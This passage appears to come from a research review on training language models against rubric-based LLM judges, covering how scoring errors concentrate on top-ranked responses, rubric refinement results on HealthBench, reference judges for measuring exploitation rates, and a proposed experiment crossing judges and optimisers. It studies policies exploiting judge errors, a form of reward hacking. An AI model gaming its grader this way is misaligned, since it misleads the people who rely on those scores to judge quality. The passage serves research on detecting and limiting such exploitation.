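where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of a top-scoring response by 148 times as much as that of a bottom-scoring one. About 40% of the trained policy's responses then come from the tenth that the judge originally ranked highest. Errors among those responses matter far more than errors among the rest.

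The theory explains stalled progress better than it explains collapse. Suppose the judge ranks the best tenth of responses in reverse order but ranks the rest correctly. Even with no limit on drift, the policy settles on responses better than 90% of what it wrote before training. Quality falls below the starting level only if the judge ranks poor responses near the top, as it did in the reasoning-judge experiment.

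The practical results are still encouraging. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refine each rubric by finding what distinguished two strong responses, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO.

| Rubric | HealthBench | Win rate on medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 30.0% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 29.1% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 31.6% | 26.5% |
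| Refined with four excellent pairs | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four excellent and varied pairs | 35.1% | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 both refined the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so its own preferences may have inflated the win rates. The 5-point gain on HealthBench is more convincing because physicians wrote the criteria. Finer criteria could also help by breaking ties between good responses, since a group whose responses all score the same provides no training signal.

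### What a reference judge can establish

A reference judge is most informative when it scores the same responses with the same rubric as the training judge, because any difference in scores must then come from the judges. The trend matters more than the gap at one moment. A reference judge that is always five points too strict would lower its whole curve by five points, but this fixed bias couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. *Rubric Dropout* makes this argument and acknowledges that errors could still cause such a divergence if they change as the policy changes.

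The exact rate of exploitation is much less certain. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same 45 rubrics, responses and training-judge scores when only the reference judge's configuration changed. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the reference judge and its instructions are the same.

Agreement among several strong models also doesn't prove that they are accurate. Each member of the Scale AI panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. The members scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 when compared with medical and scientific experts on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. Mahmoud and colleagues place this within the usual range of agreement between human experts. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 on the same test, so the panel was no closer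 to the experts than the judge it was checking. The weak judge scored 75 to 76.

That comparison used responses from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge, so it can't rule out the failure that Liu and colleagues found only by reading the responses. A reference judge that uses the training rubric also can't detect flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. To find those, experts need to compare responses from the trained and untrained policies without seeing the rubric or knowing which policy wrote which response.

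### Varying the judge and the optimiser together

None of the studies discussed here has compared several optimisers under each of several judges, so the claim that scoring errors matter more remains untested. The Scale AI experiment changed the judge but kept GRPO fixed, while *Rubric Dropout* changed the reward and kept the same judge. Liu and colleagues added a drift penalty, but only with judges that scored directly.

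The separate results don't show whether judge strength or credit assignment matters more. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one raised the HealthBench score at the end of training by nearly 4 points. With the judge fixed, CoCA's finer credit assignment scored almost 7 points higher than uniform credit. The policies, prompts and graders differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Both figures also come from rubric-based grading, which can miss a decline in overall quality.

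The two choices may also interact, since both CoCA and group scaling can magnify a judge's errors. A faster optimiser could peak higher with a good judge but decline sooner with a poor one.

A crossed experiment would train one policy with weak and strong judges, original and repaired rubrics, and three optimisers: GRPO with group scaling, GRPO without it, and CoCA. Each of the twelve combinations would need several runs and its own tuned learning rate. A reference judge would score every checkpoint, and experts who hadn't seen the rubric would compare a sample of responses with the untrained policy's. If changing the judge or rubric changes the experts' ratings more than changing the optimiser does, scoring errors limit response quality more than the optimiser does. If the best optimiser with the strong judge is among the worst with the weak one, judges and optimisers can't be ranked separately,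 and developers would have to test optimisers with the judge they intend to use.
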